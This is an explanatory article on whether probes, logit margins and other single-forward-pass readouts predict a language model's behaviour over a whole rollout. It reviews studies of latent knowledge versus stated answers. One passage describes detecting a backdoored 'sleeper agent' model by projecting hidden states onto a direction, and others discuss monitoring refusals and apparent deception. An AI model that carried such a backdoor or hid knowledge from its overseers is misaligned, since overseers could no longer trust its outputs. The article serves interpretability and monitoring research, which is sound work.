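# Predicting a language model's multi-step behaviour from a single forward pass

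## One forward pass and a whole run: what is compared

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece comes next. Everything it writes, from a one-word answer to an instruction to delete a file, is a series of these predictions. Interpretability research studies the numbers the network computes while making a prediction, in order to explain or forecast its behaviour. Most interpretability methods examine a single prediction, but the behaviour that worries people (a refusal, a flattering verdict, a false report about a finished task) can take hundreds or thousands of predictions to appear. Whether a measurement taken during one prediction forecasts the outcome of the whole series has to be tested, and the answer differs a good deal from one behaviour to the next.

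### From tokens to a rollout

The network works on tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that researchers often study, the list has 3,584 entries. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, 28 of them in that model. Inside each layer an attention module carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a second module, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the rule, which in simplified form is

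h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ. This vector is the hidden state, also called an activation. One run of the network over all the text so far is a forward pass.

After the last layer the network multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result, z = U·h, gives each token a score, its logit. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

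p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T), with the sum running over every token u

T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model chooses. As T falls towards zero, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all the probability.

The forward pass ends with these probabilities. A separate, simple program then draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the text. One complete output is called a rollout.

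All the randomness comes from that draw, since the same text gives the same logits. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) study reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They point out that a single forward pass is deterministic, while a chain of thought is one sample from a distribution over many possible chains. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) represents such a distribution as a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible next token is a branch with its own probability, and the probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities along its path. The whole tree is too large to list, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a ten-token answer has about 10⁴⁷ possible paths.

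### Reading a single pass

A measurement taken from one forward pass is a single-pass readout. The simplest is the logit margin, the difference between the scores of two candidate next tokens:

m = z(YES) − z(NO)

At temperature 1 the odds of YES against NO are exp(m), so a margin of 2 makes YES about 7.4 times as likely as NO. Computing the margin requires no training, but it describes only the next token. Some companies release token probabilities through their interfaces. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) notes that these also describe only the next token, and that uncertainty about complete answers has to be estimated another way, such as by repeated sampling. If a reasoning model is about to write three pages of working, the margin between YES and NO at the end of the question compares two tokens that it will probably not write next.

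A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They collect states from many prompts, label each one with the property of interest (say, whether the model went on to refuse) and fit one weight for every entry of the vector:

score = w·h + b, and probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Here w·h means that each weight multiplies its entry and the products add up to a single number.

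Subtracting averages is a cheaper way to get the weights. Researchers take the mean hidden state over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the mean over examples that do not:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

The projection of a new hidden state onto this direction, s = h·v, measures how far the state lies towards the side that shows the behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that used this projection on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt, and then to do harm. The experimenters built their direction from prompts as simple as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by yes in one set and no in the other. The projection separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random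 positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) This is close to an ideal case for a single-pass readout, because the trigger is in the prompt and almost determines the behaviour before the model generates its first token.

The margin, the probe and the projection are each a weighted sum of the entries of one hidden state, but their weights come from different places. For the margin, the hidden state is the last one and the weights are the difference between two rows of U.

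The direction v can also serve as an intervention. In steering, researchers add it to the hidden states while the model generates,

h′ = h + αv

with α as the strength, and then look at whether the behaviour changes. The readout comes from one pass. Steering acts on the whole run, because each altered token becomes part of the text that every later pass takes in.

### Why explanations stop at one token

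Interpretability researchers have a practical reason for studying a single forward pass, and it is clearest in work on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that largely reproduces some output. To find one, researchers replace the signal on a connection with the signal from an altered version of the question and measure how much the output changes, usually by the change in the logit margin between the correct token and an incorrect one.

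Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, found circuits for individual questions. In a small Llama model with 386,713 connections, a circuit of about 5,000 of them (1.3%) recovered on average about 60% of the model's performance on a multiple-choice question. The procedure needs the answer to appear in a single place, here the letter of the chosen option. Wu and Barez write that their method, like all existing methods of circuit discovery, handles only one-token outputs, because tracing causes across connections and across many forward passes is complex and no study has fully managed it.

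Barez and colleagues make the same point in their survey, but it is hardly independent evidence, since both of the people who wrote *Query Circuits* also worked on the survey. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), an earlier paper from outside that group, also notes that almost all of the mechanistic literature deals with single-token outputs. It tries to go further by scoring either each token of an expected answer in turn or the sequence as a whole, though most of its analysis concerns two-token answers.

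*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that studying only the pass that emits the final answer is enough, since long reasoning is carried by intermediate steps and later tokens depend on earlier commitments. If the chain of thought already ends by concluding that option B is right, the last pass has little to do except copy the letter. A perfect circuit for that pass would explain the copying but not how the model reached B.

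### The behaviour probability

Prediction needs a target. For a prompt x and a complete output y, let B(x, y) be 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The behaviour probability is

q(x) = Σ P(y | x) · B(x, y), with the sum running over all possible outputs y

or in words, the share of rollouts from x that show the behaviour. Since nobody can carry out the sum, researchers estimate it by resampling: they generate n rollouts from the same prompt and count.

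Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, used ten rollouts per prompt. They checked the final answer letter automatically for multiple-choice questions and used a second language model, which can make mistakes, to judge refusals. On 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on model and dataset, the ten rollouts did not all agree, so there is no single behaviour to predict for those prompts.

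The same definition works from any point in a run. For example, researchers can cut a rollout after its tenth sentence and resample with the prompt and partial output as the new starting text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, where the value of a partial text is the average reward over its possible completions. If the reward is 1 when the behaviour appears and 0 otherwise, that value is the behaviour probability, and its change across a step measures how much the step mattered.

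Estimates from a few rollouts are rough. The standard error of a share from n rollouts is √(q(1−q)/n), which is largest at q = 0.5. With ten rollouts it reaches 0.16, so a prompt with a true q of 0.5 will often give a share of 0.3 or 0.7. With the 100 rollouts per sentence that Macar and colleagues used, it falls to 0.05. Unanimous results mislead too, since a prompt with a true q of 0.9 gives ten successes in ten rollouts about 35% of the time. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends a Bayesian estimate for small samples, which starts from a prior belief about the probability and updates it on the observed trials. With a uniform prior, ten successes in ten trials give an estimate of 11/12, about 0.92, compared with a raw share of 1.

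### A ceiling on accuracy

Randomness puts a limit on how well anyone can predict a single rollout from the prompt. Suppose a predictor must guess, for each prompt, whether the next rollout will show the behaviour. If it guesses yes, it is right with probability q(x). If it guesses no, it is right with probability 1 − q(x). The best it can do on that prompt is the larger of the two, and mixing the guesses at random only yields an average of them. Over a set of prompts, then,

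accuracy ≤ mean of max(q(x), 1 − q(x))

This holds for any predictor that has only the prompt. It also holds for one that has the hidden states from the pass over the prompt, since the prompt and the weights determine those states.

Suppose a model never shows the behaviour on three of ten prompts (q = 0), always shows it on another three (q = 1), and shows it half the time on the remaining four (q = 0.5). A predictor given the exact value of every q would always be right on the first six prompts and right half the time on the other four, for an expected accuracy of (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/10, or 80%. A probe that scores 78% on these prompts is therefore nearly perfect, though its score would look mediocre if the maximum were assumed to be 100%.

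Other scores have similar limits. On these ten prompts, the best possible AUC over single rollouts is 0.92, because no probe can do better than chance at ranking a positive rollout above a negative one when both come from coin-flip prompts. If a paper reports accuracy or AUC without estimating q, readers can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak probe or an unpredictable model.

Estimating the ceiling from a small number of rollouts tends to overstate it. In ten rollouts, a coin-flip prompt rarely splits exactly five to five, and the larger share averages about 0.62. With ten rollouts for each of the ten prompts, the estimated ceiling would average about 85%, five points too high.

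The ceiling on accuracy also changes as the text grows. Suppose a prompt leads to the behaviour in half of all runs, and that after the opening sentence the probability of the behaviour is 0.9 in half the runs and 0.1 in the other half. A predictor given only the prompt can do no better than 50%, but one also given the opening sentence can reach 90%. The same high accuracy is therefore much less impressive late in a chain of thought than at the end of the prompt.

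### What the prompt fixes and what the pass has computed

The weights, prompt and temperature determine the distribution over rollouts, so they determine q(x) exactly. Anyone who has all three has enough information to work out q(x), for example by resampling. This information ceiling on a probe is looser than the limit set by a single forward pass, which computes only the distribution of the next token. The hidden states may encode more than that, since training also favours computing information that later tokens will need, but they are not guaranteed to encode the outcome.

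At zero temperature the model's output is deterministic, so every prompt has a q of 0 or 1 and the ceiling rises to 100%. But a problem that takes the model two thousand tokens of working is still unsolved when the pass over the prompt ends. A probe at that point can detect only what the pass has computed, perhaps that the problem resembles others on which the model tends to fail.

*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change* is based on serial depth, the number of steps a computation can perform one after another. A 28-layer model has 28 layers in one forward pass, but when it writes 1,000 tokens, a result can go through as many as 28,000 layers. Some problems need more sequential steps than a single pass provides.

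*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a small example from models that must choose between intervening and holding back. Before any reasoning, probes on the hidden states did only modestly better than a classifier given only the words of the input. After the reasoning, the probes did substantially better, so information about the decision had accumulated in the hidden states during the reasoning.

### Four tests of "predicts"

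Researchers use "predicts" in at least four senses, and a readout can predict behaviour in one sense but not the others. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested one probe in all four, though on a modest behaviour. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct physics problems that contained an irrelevant detail. One problem asked for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentioned the laboratory's floor area. The model correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor measured 10 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost three times as high with the smaller floor.

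Mishra and colleagues called a problem sensitive if changing the detail could cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 1.65 or more. They measured this by feeding in the right answer and reading off its probability, without a long rollout. Half of their 140 labelled problems were sensitive, and the probe's task was to identify these from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

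AUC measures how well the readout ranks cases. The probe reached 0.760 when it averaged hidden states over four versions of a problem, and a separately tuned probe reached 0.747 from one version. A probe can raise its AUC by using a shortcut. On 15 new problem families, a probe with frozen weights scored 0.820 overall but only about 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail, so part of the higher figure came from telling the types apart.

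The Brier score measures how accurate a probe's probabilities are, which AUC does not. A probe that gives 0.1 to every prompt where the behaviour never occurs and 0.2 to every prompt where it always does has a perfect AUC but inaccurate probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and a constant guess of 0.5 scores 0.25. Mishra and colleagues' probe scored 0.204, a small improvement on that guess and the lowest score of any single predictor they tried. Where behaviour is random, even a perfect predictor scores above zero. On the ten prompts above, knowing q exactly would still give a Brier score of 0.1 on single rollouts.

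Comparing a probe with a predictor that sees only the text shows whether the model's activations add information beyond the wording of the prompt. Anyone can tell from the words alone that a question about explosives is likely to be refused. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual way to build this text-only baseline. Each prompt becomes a list of word counts, with common words weighted down, and a logistic regression learns one weight per word. A linear probe works the same way but takes the model's activations as input. The paper also tests word pairs, short runs of characters and prompt length, and uses the strongest of these predictors as the baseline. Mishra and colleagues' word classifier reached an AUC of 0.651, well below the probe's.

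They also tried the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability and requires only the model's output. It reached 0.727, and a paired comparison could not distinguish it from the probe. A monitor for this behaviour could therefore do nearly as well without access to hidden states.

A probe may also learn the task by itself. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, it may memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed an older language model for parts of speech and, as a control, assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap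 between the two scores, which they called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the complex one, so the complex probe's result is much weaker evidence about the model.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises their design because it gives a control word such as "love" one fixed tag, although in English the word can be a noun or a verb. The paper argues that the control therefore hardly resembles language and rewards pure memorising. The general idea of using a control has survived this objection.

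In long runs, a probe could predict success from position alone, since states from some points in a text may go with success more often than states from others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in its main results beat this control, by 0.284 AUC on average in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

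Does changing it change the behaviour? Steering is one way to find out. Removal is another: researchers subtract from each hidden state its component along the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

and measure what happens to the output. Neither is decisive. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model may hold the same information in several places, so an unchanged output does not prove that it made no use of the direction, and a steering vector may work by disturbing other things as well.

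Mishra and colleagues disabled four attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) at layer 16 and found that the sensitivity vanished on a panel of 20 problems, while random disturbances of the same size removed about 2% of it. This is good evidence about where the behaviour arises, but weaker evidence about the probe, because the probe read layer 18 and the intervention did not act on the probe's own direction.

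A barometer forecasts rain, but moving its needle by hand doesn't change the weather. Similarly, a probe may predict a model's behaviour from information the model doesn't use. Barez and colleagues therefore accept a probe without causal evidence when it is only used to raise an alarm, as with the sleeper agent, but ask for an intervention when the claim is that the model uses the information.

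## Yes-or-no questions: correct inside, wrong in the answer

One-word answers are the easiest behaviour to compare with a forward pass, because a single pass can produce the whole answer. Even here, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, built a case in which a probe and the model's reply disagree about as much as possible. They then worked out where the correct verdict is lost between the hidden state and the printed word.

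### Twelve hundred times YES

The main model is Qwen3-0.6B, which is very small by current standards, with about 0.6 billion weights. Each prompt lists the premises of a logical argument, gives a candidate conclusion, asks whether it follows and tells the model to reply with one word, YES or NO. The 600 arguments come from an existing set of 30 proof structures, each 8 to 16 steps long and written out in 20 subject areas. Every argument appears twice, once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single change of meaning.

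The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Listing the options in the other order made no difference. When the experimenters negated the question, which reverses every correct answer, the model answered NO a few times and its accuracy fell to 38%, because most of those NOs were for foils, where YES was now correct. This pattern would be odd for a model with no information about which conclusions are valid.

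A linear probe could read the correct answer from the model's hidden states. To keep the probe from memorising particular arguments, Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every structure. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the trials correctly, while the model's own replies to the same questions were no better than chance.

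A language model wrote the 600 foils, and 527 of them flip a statement from positive to negative or the reverse, so the probe might have reached that score by spotting negations or some habit of the foil writer rather than by tracking logic. Villuri and colleagues therefore generated another 503 foils using fixed rules instead of a language model, and the tested model answered YES to all of those too. The probe did equally well overall on the enlarged set. Its AUC was still 0.897 on 73 foils that used almost exactly the same words as the true conclusion but swapped the roles or the clauses. Scoring conclusions by how many words they share with the premises gave an AUC of only 0.759 on the main set.

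The most informative control removed the premises. A probe given only the candidate conclusion still reached 0.817, and since it had no premises to check the conclusion against, it must have relied on plausibility. Plausibility was nearly enough for negated sentences, where this probe reached 0.933. It helped little with foils that swap who does what to whom, where the probe reached 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The hidden states therefore do contain information about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but the headline 0.964 overstates how much of the probe's performance depends on logic.

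### Where the verdict gets lost

The logit margin is m = u·h, where h is the final hidden state and u is the YES row of the output matrix minus the NO row. In forced choice, the decoder can only choose between these two words, so at zero temperature it prints YES when m is above zero and NO when m is below. This reduces the vector h to one number, and then that number to one of two words. Neither step can add information about the verdict, but either can lose some.

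For Qwen3-0.6B, the probe's AUC was 0.964, the margin's was 0.887 and the printed word's was 0.5, which is chance level. Most of the information about the correct answer was therefore still present in the model's output scores and was lost only when the model chose which word to print. Anyone with access to token probabilities could read it from those scores without training a probe.

A model can rank conclusions well and still give useless yes-or-no answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose four true conclusions have margins of 3.9, 3.6, 3.3 and 2.7, and four foils have margins of 3.4, 2.6, 2.3 and 1.9. The true conclusion has the higher margin in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a true conclusion and a foil, so the AUC is 0.875. But all eight margins are above zero, so the model prints YES every time and gets four right. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.65 would give seven correct answers.

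These eight margins average 2.96, with a standard deviation of 0.65, so their mean lies about 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off. Villuri and colleagues measured the same distance, +4.6σ, in the real model and call it the threshold offset.

The margins in this example also affect the behaviour probability. If the model prints one of the two words, at temperature 1 it answers NO about 2% of the time when the margin is 3.9 and about 13% of the time when the margin is 1.9. Resampling each question a few hundred times would therefore recover much of the ranking, but most evaluations take one answer at temperature zero, which would make the model look unable to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

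The loss could have come from u itself, if u pointed in a direction that had little to do with validity. In the 0.6B version of the model, u did contribute to the loss, since true conclusions and foils were 75% as far apart along u as along the probe's direction. In the 4B version, the two directions separated them equally well.

Some other information does not reach the margin between the YES and NO logits. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a certain object was in a picture. Probes could recover almost everything about the scene from the hidden states. The YES and NO logits mainly held information that could change the answer, such as how much noise the experimenters had added to the image. Details irrelevant to the question, such as the object's material, could be recovered only from a longer list of top logits.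 The margin's narrowness limits it for most purposes, but not for forecasting a forced YES or NO.

### One number, or four examples

If the fault is a misplaced cut-off, moving the cut-off should correct the answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single cut-off on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The fitted value hardly varied (2.93 ± 0.02), and it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked just as well, but this relies on half the conclusions being true, which someone using the model outside a benchmark wouldn't know.

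The cut-off also transfers poorly between prompts. When the experimenters reworded the question, a cut-off taken from another wording gave between 63% and 83% accuracy, depending on how similar the two offsets were. They also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This is partly arithmetic, since a large offset lowers accuracy. However, the ranking by margin changed much less than the answers did, so changing the prompt mostly shifted the offset.

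Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted number. The offset went from +4.64σ to +0.01σ and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC barely changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). Most of the improvement came from recentring the scores rather than from the model learning the task. The order of the individual trials also shifted somewhat, so recentring doesn't fully explain the effect.

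Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised its score to 90.2%, well above what any cut-off on the original margin could achieve, so writing more text seems to have added computation. The probe scored about the same, 89.8%, on the pass before any reasoning. Villuri and colleagues leave open how the reasoning produced the model's result.

Some larger models also give constant answers. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where Yes is right or on those where No is right, whichever was lower, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only 9 models beat chance. Because the score uses only the answers, it can't by itself distinguish a bad cut-off from a real failure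 to work out the inference.

### Replies with neither word

Larger models from the same family mostly escaped the threshold problem, as Villuri and colleagues' results show:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reply, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
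| Margin with fitted cut-off, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model does worse than the 4B model when it replies freely, although its margin and its probe are at least as good. This is because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the scoring counted those as wrong. Its cut-off was fine, and it was right on 93.7% of the other 1,087 replies. The margin can't show this problem because it compares only the words YES and NO.

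Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied a broader form of this problem in *My Answer is C*. Many benchmarks grade a multiple-choice question by which option letter is most probable as the first token of the reply. The paper compared that letter with the model's written answer. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of the questions in a general-knowledge exam, and accuracy was 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. Chat models often open with a word like "Sure", or refuse, so the reply starts with none of the option letters being compared. On survey questions about public opinion, the mismatch reached 66.2%, much of it from refusals. Asking firmly for a single letter usually reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

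A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that written answers also depended less than first-token answers on the order of the options. When the mismatch between the two exceeded 50%, this held even after the first-token answers were corrected for the model's preference for certain letters.

This is compatible with the Qwen3-8B result, even though the margin there was more accurate than the reply. The margin is useful when the model is about to write one of the two words but its threshold for choosing between them is wrong, and misleading when the answer comes later in the reply or not at all. The models in the 2024 work are old now, but first-token scores still have to be checked against complete replies. The same caution applies to steering tests that use multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended ones.

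### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Suppose a model's answers say nothing about the truth. Villuri and colleagues use the margin and a probe to sort out why:

| Regime | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new cut-off, or a better prompt |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

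Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated on the logic task, but it also shows a little concealment, since the probe beats the margin by 0.076. The gap shrinks to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B. One finding, from a test where the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, fits none of the rows. The 4B model's margin in one arrangement had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse, and moving the cut-off cannot fix that.

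The method must be able to show when knowledge is absent. If a task has enough giveaways, the method will appear to find hidden knowledge anywhere, so Villuri and colleagues built a second task without giveaways. The prompt describes an ant moving on a grid ("move 3 units left; move 2 units up") and states an end position. Every false position is the true end point of some other path, so false answers look exactly like true ones, and a probe given only the stated position scored 0.500.

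Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close to chance, even though the probe had 1,600 trials. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The short paths are the better evidence for concealment, meaning a partial computation that doesn't reach the output. The long paths are reassuring about the method, though a linear probe can only rule out information that is linearly readable.

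### When the model writes its own answer

All of these results depend on restricting the model to YES or NO answers, but most claims about hidden knowledge come from experiments where the model writes freely. Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion themselves, and their probes at first seemed to predict which conclusions would be correct.

Then they fitted a baseline to ten features of the visible text, such as its length, its format and whether the sentence was complete. With correctness labels assigned by keyword matching, the baseline had an AUC of 0.870 on new material, against 0.856 for the probe. With more careful labels from two strong language models, it beat the probe by 12 to 13 points at 4B. The baseline did well because these models usually failed by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are visible in the text. Even before the answer began, four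 measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on new material.

The keyword labels were also unreliable, marking 15.7% of the answers correct where strict judging accepted 5.5%. Keyword overlap is a property of the text, so it can be predicted from any hidden state that reflects the text, and the result looks like internal knowledge of whether the answer is correct. The hidden states may still have contained such knowledge, but the usual experiment can't show that they did.

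### How much hidden knowledge is left

Before the Qwen3 experiments, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with direct questions in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Some researchers had described disagreements between probes and answers as lying. Liu and colleagues reserved the word "deception" for cases where the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong, and found many of those in only one of three datasets. More often, either the probe or the answer was unsure, or each did better on different questions. Much of the probes' advantage came from giving probabilities that better matched how often the probes were right.

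The dataset with the apparent deception consisted of true and false statements, and the models' direct answers there were about 50% accurate. A model with a misplaced cut-off would score the same. Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would change the result, which fits the later threshold account, although they didn't test for an offset. At first, only the probe had been trained on the task. When they trained GPT-2 XL further on correct question-and-answer pairs, its direct answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

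The same objection applies to *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its probes were trained to sort user requests into eight classes, by whether they need outside information, some processing or a change to the world. The probes were right on 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, while the models' own answers, after four examples in the prompt, were right on 54% to 69%, a gap of 25 to 38 points. Text-only baselines scored 83% to 86%, so most of the gap comes from comparing a classifier trained on 1,600 labelled examples with a prompt containing four. Choo and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but they did not include the logit margin in their comparison, which is the obvious missing test.

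Two studies of factual questions are harder to explain away. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) probed hidden states at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions, the probe detected errors by Mistral-7b-instruct with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. The warning about visible text applies less here, because a wrong city looks much like a right one. But probes applied to a different dataset rarely did better than the output probabilities, so what they found was specific to the kind of question.

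Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, chose a definition that a misplaced cut-off can't satisfy. For one question they collect many candidate answers and count the pairs, one correct and one incorrect, in which a score puts the correct answer higher:

K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

K depends only on how the candidates are ranked, so adding the same offset to every candidate's score does not change it. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, probes beat every score based on output probabilities in all three models tested, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, but the probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. In 9% of questions,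 the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is the best evidence for concealment, but the practical effect is modest. Letting the probe choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. The comparison is also between a trained probe and untrained output scores, so it doesn't show how much of the gap ordinary further training of the model would close.

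Another control tests whether a probe detects knowledge specific to the model being predicted. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. Across full test sets, the other model's states worked about as well, so much of what such probes detect is how hard the question is. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual recall and none for mathematics. Even for facts, the signal may reflect something other than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored associations, and that false answers that come from strong associations look much like true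 ones.

So some hidden knowledge survives, mostly for facts, and much less than the early claims implied. Forecasting behaviour has a further problem that better controls can't fix, because the 0.964 probe was trained to predict the right answer rather than the model's reply. As a forecast of Qwen3-0.6B's replies, which were always YES, it would have been wrong about half the time, while the sign of the margin predicted every reply correctly.

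The difference persists when the answer takes several steps. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in chains of arithmetic. In all five model set-ups, a probe distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98. But among the corrupted chains, the same probe did little better than guessing at predicting whether the model would recover or give a wrong answer.

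## Answers and tool calls that can be read before any reasoning is written

Villuri and colleagues' probe forecast the model's replies badly because they trained it to find the right answer. Other researchers train a probe on whatever the model goes on to say or do, right or wrong, and apply it at the last token before the model starts to reason. Two studies from 2026, one about yes-or-no answers and the other about calling tools, make good forecasts this way. Both draw a version of the conclusion that the reasoning is for show and could not have changed the outcome, but neither collected the evidence needed to support it.

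### Yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, worked with five small instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests but not to deliberate at length. Two came from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5. The models answered four kinds of question:

- Anachronisms: does a sentence put something in the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
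- Logical deduction: given a few facts about, say, the order of three books on a shelf, is a further statement about them plausible?
- Social chemistry: is an action, such as keeping things clean, appropriate?
- Sports understanding: is a sentence about an athlete plausible?

Each prompt contains four worked examples with reasoning and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The final colon is the last token before the model writes anything, and the probe reads the hidden state there. Its direction w is again a difference of averages, here between runs that end in yes and runs that end in no. Its score is the cosine of the angle between w and a new hidden state:

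s = h·w / (|h| |w|)

The experimenters shuffled which option was (A) and which was (B), and they labelled each run by the meaning of the answer, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. They used 500 questions of each kind to build the direction and another 500 to test it. These are the AUCs at the best layer, with a last column for how many points of accuracy the written reasoning added, averaged over the five models:

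| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | +1.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | +9.7 |
| Social chemistry | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | +9.4 |

The probe exceeds 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations, but never on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues point out that probes are weakest where reasoning helps most, and infer that on logical deduction the model works out its answer while it writes. The trend holds only loosely. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports as on logical deduction, yet the sports probes are far better. Within logical deduction the relation reverses, since Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and has the best probe,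 while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and has the worst.

The models sampled their answers at temperature 0.7, so prompts whose answers varied substantially between runs would have lowered any probe's AUC. An average of 0.996 is therefore possible only if nearly every question about anachronisms or social behaviour leads to the same answer run after run. The low scores could mean that the pass over the prompt has not yet computed the answer, or that the answer varies too much between runs for anything to predict it. Resampling each question would separate these explanations, but the study did not include it.

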